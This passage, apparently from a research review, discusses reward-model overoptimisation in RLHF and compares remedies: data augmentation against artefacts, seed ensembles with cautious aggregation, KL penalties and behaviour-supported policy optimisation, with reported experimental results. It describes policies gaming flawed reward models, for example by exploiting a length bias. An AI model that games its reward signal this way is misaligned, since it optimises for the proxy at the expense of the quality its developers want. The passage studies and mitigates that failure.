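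This reply works well for artefacts that vary in the training data, but it is weaker for patterns that are rare there and that optimisation makes common. If hardly any of the training stories contain the word "galactic", ties between those stories will do little to reduce the reward model's bonus for that word. The limit on benchmarks applies to broad methods as much as to narrow ones, so developers of broad methods still need to examine optimised outputs.

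The retraining experiment by Baldo and colleagues comes closest to testing this reply, because its new pairs targeted 20 habits at once. Quality still declined, and the cold, very short answers suggest that correcting for many artefacts can also overshoot. However, the pairs covered only habits that a language model had identified. A similar experiment with ties or borrowed responses would be a fairer test of methods that don't need a list of habits.

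### Ensembles and supported responses

Some remedies leave the training data unchanged and alter how the policy uses the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in random seed. The reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, neither method showed overoptimisation in best-of-n up to n = 12,500, and final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with single reward models. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation, because one model's large mistake can still raise it.

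Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps, the two cautious versions reduced it but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. The penalty had a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and did not noticeably lower the final gold score.

Dai and colleagues instead discourage the policy from leaving the region where the reward model is reliable. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), uses the reward model's next-token predictions to identify tokens that are extremely unlikely under the preference data. It assigns these tokens the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid them, and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the starting policy, including those the reward model can score reliably.

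The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising for all three reward models and ended higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, a cap on the reward or ensembles of four models. Most of the alternatives overoptimised. BSPO also still worked at KL divergences where KL penalties had failed. The researchers attribute the ensembles' problems to errors their members share on unfamiliar responses.

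BSPO assumes that the reward model is accurate on supported responses. If annotators favour long answers and the preference data contains many of them, every token in a long answer may be supported, and the policy can then exploit the bias freely. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO relies on a well-trained reward model and that human preferences vary more than a gold model's. They also suggest combining BSPO with methods that make the reward model generalise better. Augmentation against artefacts would suit this purpose because it addresses biases within the supported region.

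Neither experiment included smoothing or augmentation, so they can't show whether using the reward model better achieves more than improving its training data. The closest comparison is in Baldo and colleagues' counselling task. The policy's MindEval score still declined when the policy trained on the retrained reward model alone, and it reached a higher level when Dynalize added penalties during training.
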